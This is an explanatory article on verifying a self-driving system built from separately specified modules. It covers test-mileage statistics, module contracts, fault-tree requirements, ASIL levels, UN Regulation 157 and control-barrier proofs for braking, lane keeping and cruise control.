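# Building a self-driving system from separately verified deterministic modules

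## Why a driving system is hard to verify, and what building it from parts promises

A self-driving system uses sensors, computers and software to drive a road vehicle without a person at the controls. Engineers have worked on such systems since at least the 1980s, and most have split driving into separate jobs. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. Perception software turns the data into a list of nearby objects, and localisation software works out where the car is on a map. Prediction software estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then chooses a path and a speed, and control software converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands.

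Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between two parked cars. In the camera image this is a small patch of changed pixels. Perception has to identify the patch as a person and estimate the distance, prediction has to estimate the person's likely path across the lane, planning has to choose to stop, and control has to convert that choice into brake pressure. All of this has to finish in a fraction of a second, and a mistake early in the sequence can cause errors in every later step.

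A modular driving system gives each job to a separate module, which has defined inputs and outputs and which engineers can test on its own. An end-to-end system is instead trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a path or control commands. Early end-to-end systems were single networks that mapped a camera image to a steering angle, but many current ones have internal stages that resemble modules. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), these systems are still end-to-end because training tunes their stages together towards the final driving behaviour.

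End-to-end systems have fewer components than modular ones, but *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists their lack of interpretability as a significant challenge. When an end-to-end system swerves, it is hard to find out why. Modular systems are easier to inspect and constrain. In *A Survey of Autonomous Driving*, Yurtsever, Lambert and colleagues (2020) give the example of a hard-coded emergency rule that engineers can add on top of a complicated planner without changing its inner workings. They list the disadvantages of modular systems as over-complexity and errors that spread from one module to the next.

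Bozga and Sifakis (2024) note that modular systems still generally rely on neural networks for perception and prediction, and on traditional engineering for planning and control. A car built entirely from deterministic modules, which always give the same output for the same input and internal state, is a special and rather demanding case.

Whichever design a developer picks, showing that it is safe involves two separate tasks. Verification means showing that a part or system meets its written requirements. Validation means showing that the requirements and the finished system are adequate for real roads. For example, a car travelling at 72 km/h might be required to stop within 40 metres on dry asphalt. If it stops in 35 metres in every track test, the tests verify that requirement. Validation would still have to establish whether 40 metres is short enough on a street where children run out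 from behind vans.

The requirement must also specify the conditions in which it applies. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. For the braking requirement, it might be dry motorways at up to 130 km/h. A car that slides on ice has not violated that requirement, but failing to detect that it had left its domain would still be a problem.

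### Why test driving cannot approve a new system

It is hard to validate a self-driving car by driving it a long way and counting the crashes, because fatal crashes are rare even with human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a test fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was lower than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

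The most favourable case is a fleet that never has a fatal crash. Let r be the failure rate per mile that the developer wants to rule out. If the true rate were r, the chance of driving n miles without a failure would be (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn) for small r. For 95% confidence, that chance must fall to 5%, so rn must reach ln 20 (2.996) and the fleet must drive about 3/r miles. At the US death rate, that is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

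The distance 3/r is only a minimum. By construction, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of covering it without a death. A fleet would have to be about 4.3 times safer than human drivers to have an even chance of doing so.

Allowing for some deaths during the test pushes the distance up a great deal. Suppose the fleet really is 20% safer than human drivers, and the developer wants 95% confidence in the result and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

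n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human death rate per mile, λ₁ is the fleet's, and the two numbers in the bracket come from the normal distribution (one for the confidence level, one for the chance of detection). The answer is about 11 billion miles, or roughly five centuries for the same hundred cars. Because the gap between the rates is squared and sits in the denominator, small improvements are hopeless to demonstrate in this way. A fleet that was 5% safer would need 215 billion miles.

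A published German estimate of the test distance needed for a motorway system is similar, at 6.6 billion km. German drivers cover about 662 million km of motorway between fatal accidents. Over ten times that distance, a system no safer than they are would have ten fatal accidents on average, while one twice as safe would have five. At roughly this distance, a count of five or fewer starts to be convincing evidence that the system is safer than human drivers, but even a system twice as safe has only about an even chance of achieving it. Motorways require a longer test than other roads because they are safer, which makes the benchmark stricter. Across all German roads, the interval between fatal accidents is 210 million km, so the same calculation gives a test distance of 2.1 billion km.

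These distances also apply to only one version of the system. Strictly, any change to the software resets the count to zero, because the old miles are evidence about the old version. A correction to the parking routine probably leaves the motorway miles as informative as before, but relying on those miles requires knowing which parts of the system the correction can affect. That is hard to establish in a network trained as a whole.

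This argument applies only to approval before release, and to deaths in particular. Milder events are common enough to count. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash would do the same for reported crashes. Driverless fleets already in service are also building up records, though how much these show about the next version depends on how closely it resembles the last. But a low rate of minor crashes does not establish the rate of fatal ones, and a developer with a new system has no such record.

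### Beams, rivets and modules

Car makers use laboratory and crash tests, rather than mileage, to approve ordinary components such as curtain airbags. Kalra and Paddock mention that laboratories test an airbag's inflation time and fill capacity at a range of temperatures before the crash tests. This works because an airbag is fairly simple and a laboratory can recreate the conditions it will meet.

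Engineers can approve a steel bridge without testing it under every possible combination of lorries, wind and temperature. They test samples of the steel until they bend and break, and rivets until they shear, to learn how much each can carry and how it fails. They then calculate the force on every beam and rivet under the heaviest loading the bridge must bear, and check that the tested strength exceeds it by a margin. They may also load-test the finished bridge, mostly to check the calculation. The hope is that a self-driving system could be verified in a similar way, with modules in place of beams and the connections between them in place of rivets, so that much of the evidence comes from testing parts and from calculation.

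*Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) argues that vehicles could be verified the way computer chips are, since chips also obey physics and face complicated scenarios. Chip designers verify components separately, then verify their combinations at higher and higher levels, from circuits up to whole processor designs. Formal mathematics defines how components connect, which gives designers assurance that a verified component will still work inside something larger. The industry has validated chips and systems with trillions of transistors in this way. The method may carry over to vehicles, but chip designers choose what surrounds each transistor, while a car's designers can't control the cyclists around it.

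The bridge comparison holds only if the engineer knows how each part behaves under every load it will meet and what happens at the joints.

Steel is a friendly material for the condition on parts, because a slightly heavier load bends a beam slightly more. Braking has a similar regularity. A car moving at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes bite and a deceleration a, stops in a distance of

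d = vt + v²/2a

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, stops in 10 + 25 = 35 metres. If an obstacle is 40 metres away, the car hits it only above a critical speed of about 78 km/h. Every lower speed is safe as long as the delay and the deceleration stay the same, so engineers don't need to test them one by one. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* calls this property monotonicity and points out that ordinary software lacks it. In a program, one changed digit can trigger a different branch and a completely different output.

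Even where the formula holds, it holds only for a model. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a forum post on building up safety proofs from the bottom, points out that such a proof shows that the car will not crash if Newtonian physics is correct. The proof also depends on more ordinary assumptions, such as how well the tyres grip.

Engineers should know each module's failure modes, which are the distinct ways it can fail, such as giving no output or a late, false or inaccurate one. For a braking system, *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy*, a teaching text, lists failure to stop and unintended braking among the hazards. These two should not be added into a single error rate, because a car that fails to brake hits whatever is in front, while a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. Making the system more sensitive to obstacles also tends to reduce missed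 braking but increase false braking. Engineers can use a list of failure modes to target their tests, which is how the modular approach can reduce the number of tests they need.

The connections between modules are harder to verify than they look, because modules that each pass their own tests can still cause a crash together. For example, a perception module might report distances accurately but 0.2 seconds late, while the planner treats each report as current. At 20 metres per second the car covers 4 metres in that time, so a stationary object reported at 38 metres is really 34 metres away. If the car needs 35 metres to stop, it will hit the object.

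Engineers deal with this by writing contracts. A contract states what a module assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. The braking module's contract might assume a dry road and distance reports no more than 0.05 seconds old, and guarantee a stop from 72 km/h within 36 metres. The planner can rely on the 36 metres only while the assumptions hold, so some other part has to guarantee fresh reports. Contracts can cover perception too. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a method that first guarantees safety assuming perfect perception, then works out how much error the real perception system introduces. The contract is the range that error has to stay within. Finding the range is the difficult part because it depends on conditions such as fog and solar glare.

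Real systems have failed at these connections. Yurtsever and colleagues describe a fatal Tesla crash in which the perception module classified a white trailer as sky, the error passed down the pipeline, and the car hit the trailer. A planner that treats "no object reported" as "road clear" relies on perception never missing anything, whether or not anyone wrote that assumption down. Guan and colleagues warn that developers may improve a perception module's detection score when that score has little to do with what the planner needs. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (January 2026) expects today's methods of modular assurance to reach their limits in fully autonomous driving, though it treats them as methods to extend.

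### Deterministic, specified and analysable

Determinism helps to meet the condition on parts but does not guarantee it. A deterministic module gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same, so an engineer can replay a failed test, correct the fault and check the correction. The internal state matters because a module that remembers the last ten camera frames may respond differently to the same eleventh frame if the earlier ones differ. But determinism gives no information about how the module will respond to a slightly different input.

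A trained neural network can be deterministic, but it lacks a complete specification. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions, so the same image produces the same output, provided that the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order. A module is fully specified when its requirements determine which outputs are acceptable for every permitted input. Nobody has managed to write down which arrangements of pixels contain a pedestrian, so developers train the network on examples instead, and these cover a tiny share of the images a car will encounter.

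*Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* contrasts the deterministic models of mechanical engineering with the stochastic behaviour of data-driven software. This fairly describes two engineering cultures, but it can mislead, because a network with fixed weights can be deterministic. The uncertainty is about which images the car will encounter on the road and what the network will output for untested ones.

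A module may also be open to analysis, meaning that an engineer can work out its behaviour over a whole range of inputs without running each one. The stopping-distance formula can be analysed this way, but a large hand-written program with thousands of interacting branches may not be, even though it is deterministic and has a long requirements document. Some path planners are not deterministic, because they generate candidate paths at random and two runs on the same scene can produce different results. Yet the requirement on them can be complete (every path must clear every listed object by a metre, say), and a simple geometric calculation can check any path before the car follows it. Such a planner may be easier to trust than a deterministic network, because the evidence for it extends beyond the tested cases.

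## Dividing the driving task and setting each module's requirements

Before engineers can write contracts, they have to decide where one module ends and the next begins. They can divide the system by processing stage, with one module each for perception, prediction, planning and control, and use those same modules for every kind of driving. Or they can divide it by driving function, so that one module keeps the car in its lane, another maintains the car's distance from the vehicle in front, and a third makes emergency stops.

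### By stage or by driving function

*Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a guide by eleven companies including BMW, Intel and Baidu, divides the driving task by stage. It covers the verification of maps, localisation, sensors, planning and motion control separately.

Engineers can test each stage without the rest of the car. They can drive the perception module past a dummy and compare its reported position with the surveyed one, give a planner thousands of invented object lists without using a camera, and test the brakes on a rig. But tests of one stage don't show how well the car drives. A distance error of one metre is harmless on an empty motorway but serious in a car park, so the limit on that error has to come from outside the perception module. All the driving functions also share each stage, so if perception misses a stopped lorry, neither distance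 keeping nor emergency braking will respond to it.

Production cars already contain many modules of the second kind. *Challenges in architecting fully automated driving* (Mohan, Törngren and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which uses radar to monitor the road ahead. It works through the ordinary cruise controller, which commands the brakes and engine.

Division by function makes it easy to write requirements that a test driver can check on a track. UNECE, the United Nations commission behind many vehicle regulations, has a list of them in Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads. The tyres must not unintentionally cross the lane marking. At 60 km/h a car must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, taken as the intruder's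 tyre gets 30 cm past the marking, is more than

v_rel / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v_rel is the closing speed in metres per second. At a closing speed of 10 m/s this comes to about 1.2 seconds. The duty applies only if the intruder's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and its forward speed stays constant.

These functions still share sensors, brakes and steering. Regulation 157 has one set of sensing requirements for all of them. When distance keeping requests gentle braking and emergency braking requests full braking, a lower-level component has to select one command, and testing either function alone doesn't test that selection. Lane keeping also depends on the speed cruise control sets for a bend, and that dependency needs its own contract. Mohan and colleagues warn that adding functions one at a time over years can leave a vehicle with dependencies that a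 better design would have avoided.

The two divisions are compatible, and it makes sense to use driving functions to state what the car must do and stages to work out which part has to deliver it.

### From "no avoidable collision" to a criterion for each layer

In *Functional Decomposition Approach*, Amersbach (2020) developed a method for testing an automated driving function in layers. The method has four steps: define independent layers and their interfaces, define criteria for judging each layer, work out which outside conditions affect which layer, and generate test cases for the layers. Amersbach and Hermann Winner had earlier proposed six layers, which the table applies to a lorry standing in a motorway lane.

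| Layer | A failure that could cause the collision | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Information access | Another vehicle hides the lorry until too late | A sensor has a clear view of the lorry in time |
| Information reception | The sensors return no usable signal | The sensors detect the lorry at the required distance |
| Information processing | The software takes the lorry for an overhead sign | The software reports an obstacle in the lane, at the right distance |
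| Situational understanding | The system expects the lorry to drive off | The prediction includes the lorry staying where it is |
| Behavioural decision | The planner brakes too late | The planned path ends short of the lorry |
| Action | The brakes respond slowly or weakly | The brakes deliver the requested deceleration |

Engineers can derive such criteria with fault tree analysis. They start from an unwanted event and work backwards through its causes. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough to produce the event, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. With a single chain of layers and no backup, the gate under "avoidable collision" is an OR:

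collision = F₀ or F₁ or … or F₅

where F₀ to F₅ are the failures of the six layers. The opposite of an OR statement is an AND statement, so the car avoids the collision if the first layer does not fail, and the second does not fail, and so on. Each "does not fail" is a pass criterion for one layer.

The word "avoidable" limits what the layers have to achieve. No car travelling at 50 km/h can stop for a pedestrian who steps out five metres ahead, so hitting that pedestrian isn't a failure of the brakes. The tree also shows which errors matter, since mistaking the lorry for a bus is harmless if the planner would stop for either.

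In *Fault Tree-Based Derivation of Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, Schönemann, Winner and colleagues set numerical safety requirements for a car that parks itself in a garage. They started with the goal of not hitting people and divided the ways the car could violate it into failures to sense, plan and act. They then divided sensing failures into errors in measuring an object, in judging whether it exists, and in identifying what kind of object it is.

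The limit on measurement error comes from the geometry of parking. A car about 2 metres wide in a bay 2.3 metres wide has 15 cm to spare on each side. The error in the car's own position and the error in the object's position both use up that space, so each is limited to 7.5 cm. The required sensor range of 27.5 metres comes from an assumed worst case, in which the car meets a human driver head-on, with both cars doing 30 km/h and both braking at 8 m/s². The human driver's car covers about 14 of those metres before it starts to slow down.

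*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) extends the fault tree from function blocks down to the processors and data links. A block fails if its own computation fails or if it receives wrong inputs. Including the hardware lets engineers see when two blocks that look separate run on the same chip.

The method's weakness is that a fault tree contains only the causes somebody thought of. Schönemann and colleagues claim a more complete set of requirements but address completeness only qualitatively. They also note that some goals, such as keeping the radio link between car and garage intact, don't fit the sense, plan and act pattern.

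### A braking budget

Writing contracts for the lorry example requires numbers. Suppose the car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and brakes at 6 m/s². Braking alone takes 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres. If half a second passes between the perception report and effective braking, the car covers another 15 metres. Perception must therefore report a stationary obstacle by the time it is 90 metres away.

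Schönemann and colleagues use half a second for their parking car, with 0.3 seconds for the system to respond and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up force. With the same split, the 90 metres consist of 9 metres for planning, 6 for brake lag and 75 for braking. The contracts could then read as follows.

| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The obstacle is at least 50 cm high and in plain view, the air is clear and the sensors are clean | Reports a stationary obstacle in the lane before it is closer than 90 m, and never overstates its distance |
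| Planning | Perception and brakes keep their guarantees | Keeps the speed at or below 30 m/s and requests full braking within 0.3 s of the report |
| Brakes | The road has enough grip for 6 m/s² | Adds no more than 0.2 s of lag, then holds at least 6 m/s² until the car stops |

If perception takes 0.1 seconds to turn a lidar return into a report, the lidar has to detect the obstacle at 93 metres. With these figures, the car stops with its bumper touching the lorry, so a real budget would include a margin.

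On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², braking takes 112.5 metres and the total stopping distance rises to 127.5 metres. If perception still reports the lorry at 90 metres, the car has 75 metres left when braking begins and hits the lorry at √(30² − 2 × 4 × 75) = 17.3 m/s, or about 62 km/h. Every module has met its guarantee, but the brakes' assumption about grip was false and no contract required any module to check it.

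One repair is to make planning responsible for the speed. If R is the current reporting range and a is the deceleration that the road currently allows, planning has to keep the speed v low enough that

0.5v + v²/2a ≤ R

With a range of 90 metres and a braking deceleration of 4 m/s², the limit is about 90 km/h. On a dry road where fog has cut the range to 60 metres, the limit is 86 km/h. But some module must now estimate grip without overestimating it, which is hard to do before the car brakes.

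Regulation 157 contains a similar budget. UNECE sets a minimum forward detection range for each maximum speed, based on braking at 5 m/s². Interpolating between the values for 100 and 110 km/h gives 106 metres at 108 km/h. Braking takes 90 metres, which leaves 16 metres, or just over half a second of travel. UNECE also notes that cars can't brake that hard on slippery roads, and it requires the system to adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range and braking capability.

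### Choosing where the boundaries go

The boundary between planning and brakes in this example is close to ideal. The interface is narrow, since only a requested deceleration crosses it, and engineers can measure the delivered deceleration directly. The list of objects that perception sends to planning contains more data, though still far less than a camera image. But a list with fields for position, speed and type has no room for "something odd at 80 metres, possibly a tarpaulin", which the planning module could have used.

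Modules on either side of a boundary should also share as few outside conditions as possible. The angle of the sun affects cameras and image processing, but not a planner that receives the same object list. If the boundary ran through the middle of image processing, tests of both halves would have to cover every sun angle. Keeping such conditions on one side lets the layered method reduce the number of tests.

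Engineers should be able to compare a module's output with what actually happened. They can do this for perception because a surveyor can measure where a lorry was. Prediction is harder to check when the output is a probability. If the module gives a pedestrian a 30% chance of crossing and the pedestrian stays on the pavement, engineers can't tell from that case alone whether the forecast was wrong. They have to check such forecasts over thousands of cases. This is a reason to require the module to output a range of possible movements instead, since the prediction is wrong whenever a pedestrian moves outside the range.

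Finally, a module must not be able to disturb another by a route outside the agreed interface, a property engineers call freedom from interference. For example, an entertainment system that floods a shared data bus can delay a brake command even though the two modules exchange no data. When an old module is reused, Mohan and colleagues restrict that reuse to its existing interfaces and require any new driving software to meet the data and timing requirements set in the module's original design.

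### Integrity levels and splitting a requirement

Contracts specify what each module must do, but engineers must also decide how much care each one needs. For faults in a car's electronics, they use ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes functional safety as "looking inwards" because it concerns malfunctioning vehicle components.

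Engineers rate each hazard by its severity (how badly it could hurt people), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm) and controllability (how easily the driver or others could prevent the harm). The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the strictest. For the parking garage, Schönemann and colleagues assign C to avoiding people, B to avoiding other vehicles, A to avoiding objects and D to preventing the function from switching itself on outside the garage. A car with no driver tends to get higher levels because, as Mohan and colleagues report, the industry commonly assumes the worst rating for controllability.

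The level is assigned to the safety goal, and the requirements derived from that goal inherit it. It sets how rigorously engineers must work and is not a measured failure rate. Tables in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) show for each level whether a method is highly recommended, recommended or neither.

Strict levels are expensive to meet, so engineers may want to split a requirement into parts with lower levels. The standard permits this only when the parts are redundant. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), each part must be able to achieve the safety goal by itself, and the parts must be assigned to sufficiently independent elements. Otherwise, every part keeps the original level.

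Dividing emergency braking into perception, planning and brakes doesn't lower the safety requirement on any of them, because the car needs all three to stop. A camera channel and a radar channel that can each trigger the brakes might qualify for lower requirements. But if both run on one power supply, a single fault can disable them together, so they aren't independent. Either channel can also brake falsely, so a split that makes missed braking less likely may make false braking more likely.

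*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped develop the standard, reports that some companies had not applied the method entirely as intended. The method is meant for systematic failures, such as design mistakes, and does not reduce the levels that apply to random hardware failures. A second channel with a lower level therefore does not justify using a less reliable chip.

### When every part works as designed

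ISO 26262 barely applies to the car that hit the lorry on the wet road, because the car had no malfunction. ISO (2018), the current edition of the standard's part on integrity levels, still excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. That exclusion also covers the Tesla crash in which the perception system misidentified a white trailer as sky, if the camera and computer were working normally.

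ISO 21448 covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with hazards caused by an inadequate specification or by a sensor or algorithm that doesn't work well enough in the conditions. For the braking contracts, this means looking for situations in which the assumptions fail, such as rain, fog or an obstacle lower than 50 cm, then improving the module, changing the contract or keeping the car out of those situations. UNECE Regulation 157 has a similar requirement that a single perception error without a component failure should not cause a hazardous event.

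The standard also helps to turn a limit on harm into a limit on a module's behaviour. As *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains, ISO 21448 proposes splitting the acceptance criterion by exposure, controllability and severity. A hazardous behaviour leads to harm only if the car is in a situation where it matters, nobody can control the consequences and the result is severe enough to count. In symbols,

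tolerable rate of the behaviour = tolerable rate of harm / (P_E × P_C × P_S)

where P_E is the chance of being in such a situation when the behaviour occurs, P_C is the chance that nobody can then control it, and P_S is the chance that the result is then severe.

Suppose a developer will accept one severe injury from false braking per 100 million hours. If another car is close behind in a tenth of false stops, its driver fails to avoid a collision in a tenth of those cases, and a tenth of the collisions cause a severe injury, then one false stop in 1,000 causes a severe injury. The developer can therefore accept one false stop per 100,000 hours. These figures are invented, and the share of false stops with a car close behind is easy to get wrong. If the shadows of lorries cause most false stops, the stops will happen mainly in heavy traffic, where another car is much more likely than average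 to be close behind.

The limit on missed braking has to be much stricter. By definition, something is already in front of the car, and a driverless car may have no one to correct the mistake, so the first two factors are close to one. If half of the resulting collisions were severe, the same limit on harm would allow one missed stop per 50 million hours, which is 500 times stricter than the limit on false stops. Perception therefore needs separate error limits for missed stops and false stops.

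## Proving that lane keeping and braking modules meet their requirements

The braking budget covers one case, a car at 30 m/s that detects a lorry 90 metres away. The braking module also has to work at every other speed and distance, as both change. Engineers can prove that it does, at least for a mathematical model of the car, by showing that a car that starts in a safe state can never reach an unsafe one.

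### A safe set for braking

Suppose a car is moving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance D, and its brakes can deliver a deceleration of a. Leaving delays aside for now, it needs v²/2a metres to stop. The distance left over is

h = D − v²/2a

If h is positive, the car can still stop with h metres to spare, but if h is negative, braking can no longer prevent the collision. The safe set consists of all combinations of distance and speed for which h ≥ 0. Speed has to be included because a car one metre from the lorry at 30 m/s hasn't hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

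To keep the car inside the safe set, engineers use the control barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin h changes, and γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The condition limits how fast the car may use up its margin. The limit tightens as the margin shrinks, and at h = 0 the margin may not shrink at all. A car that always obeys the condition has a margin of at least h(0)e^(−γt) after t seconds, and this quantity never falls below zero. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the safe set, the car has a permitted action that satisfies the condition.

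In the braking example, the distance shrinks at v metres per second, and braking at b m/s² reduces the speed. The margin therefore changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v(1 − b/a)

At D = 100 m, v = 30 m/s and a = 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 75 metres and the margin h is 25 metres. With γ = 1 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 25 metres per second. Without braking, it would shrink at 30 metres per second. Solving −30(1 − b/6) ≥ −25 gives b ≥ 1, so the car must brake at 1 m/s² or more. At the same speed with a margin of only 10 metres, the minimum would be 4 m/s², and with a margin of zero, it would be the full 6 m/s².

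Full braking makes the bracketed term zero, so h stays constant. The car gets closer to the obstacle, but its stopping distance falls by the same amount, and it stops 25 metres short of it. Full braking is always available in the model and always satisfies the condition, so the module always has a permitted action, which completes the proof.

The value of γ determines how early braking starts. With γ = 1 per second, a car at 30 m/s has to start braking when its margin falls to 30 metres. With γ = 2 per second, it can wait until the margin is 15 metres, but it then has to increase its braking more quickly. Both values are safe in the model.

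On a real road, the result is only as reliable as the value of a. On the wet road from the braking budget, where braking takes 112.5 metres, the module would still calculate a margin of 25 metres when the true margin is −12.5 metres. Delay also reduces the margin. Half a second uses up 15 metres, leaving only 10 on the dry road, but engineers can include a known delay in h.

### Lane keeping and cruise control together

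*Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to two modules that run at the same time. Lane keeping steers the car, while adaptive cruise control sets the force at the wheels so that the car holds the driver's chosen speed or, if the vehicle in front is slower, keeps a safe gap.

Lane keeping and cruise control affect each other through the motion of the car. The same steering angle has a different effect at different speeds, so lane keeping depends on what cruise control does. Cruise control also has to allow for turning, because a car that is turning and sliding slightly sideways gains or loses forward speed at a rate equal to its sideways speed multiplied by its turning rate.

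Xu and colleagues dealt with the coupling by writing a contract, which the table gives with the values from their simulation.

| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Forward speed is between 15 and 30 m/s, and the road requires a turning rate of at most 0.1 radians per second | Offset from the lane centre is at most 0.9 m, sideways speed at most 1 m/s, heading error at most 0.05 radians (about 3°), turning rate at most 0.3 radians per second |
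| Adaptive cruise control | Sideways speed times turning rate is at most 0.3 m/s², and the lead car speeds up or brakes at no more than 0.25 g | Forward speed stays between 15 and 30 m/s, and the gap is at least 1.8 seconds of travel plus 0.1 m |

The 0.3 m/s² that cruise control assumes is the product of two lane-keeping guarantees, 1 m/s and 0.3 radians per second. Lane keeping relies on the speed range that cruise control guarantees. The modules can rely on each other without circular reasoning if the car starts with every quantity inside its bounds. For the contract to fail, some quantity would have to be the first to cross its bound. Until then all the assumptions would have held, so the module responsible for that quantity would still have had an action available to keep it inside.

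Finding a suitable h is much harder for lane keeping than for straight-line braking, because its model has four variables that influence one another. Xu and colleagues used a computer to search for a polynomial h. The barrier condition has to hold at every permitted state, and the computer can prove this by rewriting the relevant expression as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. The search alternates between finding a better steering rule and enlarging the safe set. It can fail at the start, and the engineer then has to change the settings and try again.

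For cruise control, the same kind of search produced an unnecessarily large following distance, which would have encouraged other drivers to cut in. Xu and colleagues instead derived the barrier from the physics of the worst case, in which the lead car brakes as hard as the contract allows and the following car responds by braking as hard as it can.

While the car drives, each module solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find the command closest to the ordinary controller's that satisfies the barrier condition. In the example of the stationary obstacle, if the ordinary controller requests no braking, the program changes the request to 1 m/s². If the controller requests 3 m/s², the program leaves the request unchanged. The solution has an exact formula, so according to Xu and colleagues, computing it takes no more processing power than running a classic industrial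 controller. The guarantee depends only on the program's override, so the ordinary controller can be a black box from a supplier, and developers can put a similar override around a learned planner.

Xu and colleagues tested the pair in CarSim, a vehicle simulator widely used in industry. Its model of the car has 16 degrees of freedom, while the proof uses much simpler equations. The simulated car started at 18 m/s on a curved road, 65 metres behind a lead car travelling at 17 m/s, with cruise control set to 22 m/s. It accelerated to 22 m/s, slowed after seven seconds to keep its distance, accelerated again, and settled at the lead car's speed. Every quantity stayed within its bounds, even though the curvature of the road changed abruptly three times.

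The simulation is evidence that the simple equations are close enough to a more realistic car model, but only for gentle driving on one road. Xu and colleagues had also run a preliminary test on small robots and left tests on a full-sized vehicle to future work.

The proof has several assumptions that a real car could violate:

- **Sensing:** The controllers know the gap, the lead car's speed and the car's own sideways motion exactly. Xu and colleagues left sensor errors to future work.
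- **Tyres:** The sideways force on a tyre grows in proportion to its slip angle, the angle between where the wheel points and where it is going. This is reasonable in ordinary driving but not on ice or in a violent swerve.
- **The lead car:** It brakes at no more than 0.25 g, or about 2.5 m/s², while a driver making an emergency stop can manage 8 m/s². It also can't stay below 15 m/s, because the following car would then have to break either its minimum speed or its minimum gap. The proof therefore doesn't cover a motorway queue.
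- **The starting state:** The car begins inside the safe set.

### When another vehicle cuts in

A vehicle that cuts in from the next lane can violate the assumption about the starting state at any time. At 22 m/s, the cruise control contract requires a gap of 39.7 metres. If a van moves into the lane 20 metres ahead, the car is outside its safe set even though its controller has worked correctly. No controller can avoid every collision caused by a cut-in, so engineers need a requirement that distinguishes avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones.

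The cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157 does this with a threshold on the time to collision. Multiplying that threshold by the closing speed, v_rel, turns it into a condition on the gap:

gap > 0.35v_rel + v_rel²/(2 × 6)

This is the stopping-distance formula again, with the closing speed in place of the car's speed, a delay of 0.35 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s². A cut-in counts as avoidable if it leaves the car with a positive margin.

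Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s and a van pulls in at a steady 15 m/s. The closing speed is 15 m/s, so the threshold is 1.6 seconds, or 24 metres. If the van is 30 metres ahead when its tyre gets 30 cm past the lane marking, the time to collision is 2 seconds and the car must avoid a collision, provided the van's sideways movement has been visible for the required 0.72 seconds. The delay uses 5.25 metres of the gap and the braking another 18.75, which leaves 6 metres.

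If the van is only 20 metres ahead, the time to collision is 1.33 seconds and this duty doesn't apply. However, the original text of the regulation, available in the legal database Lexploria, has a general clause for conditions that the specific rules leave out. It requires the system to reduce the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. That standard is harder to test, because somebody first has to decide how such a driver would react.

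The formula, by contrast, is easy to test. A test team can measure both speeds, the gap and how long the movement was visible, and can see whether the vehicles touch. The team has to agree on when to measure, because at this closing speed the gap changes by 3 metres in 0.2 seconds. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* lists a proposal to clarify how the paragraph treats the "anticipated" time to collision. Engineers also need to check which version applies to their car. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains a later series of amendments, in force since 4 January 2023.

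### Proofs, reachable sets and track tests

Barrier functions are one of several ways to check a module. Xu and colleagues mention that researchers had already verified cruise control by theorem proving, in which software checks every logical step of a proof. For the braking example, a single proof might show that full braking prevents a collision for all of the infinitely many combinations of D, v and a that satisfy D ≥ v²/(2a).

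In reachability analysis, engineers give a computer ranges of values, and it calculates every state that the car could reach from them. Suppose the obstacle is between 95 and 105 metres away, the speed is between 28 and 30 m/s, and full braking delivers between 5.5 and 6.5 m/s². The worst combination is the shortest distance with the highest speed and the weakest brakes. The car then stops in 82 metres, 13 metres short of the obstacle, so every combination in these ranges is safe. Lane keeping has four linked variables, so the worst case is not obvious and the computer has to track the entire set of states.

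| Method | What it covers | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | Every state that the theorem includes, often with no time limit | Specialist labour, some of it repeated whenever the model changes | The car or its software may not match the model |
| Reachability analysis | Every state in the chosen ranges, usually over a limited time | Computing time, which can grow steeply with the number of variables | The model may be wrong, and overestimated sets can cause false alarms |
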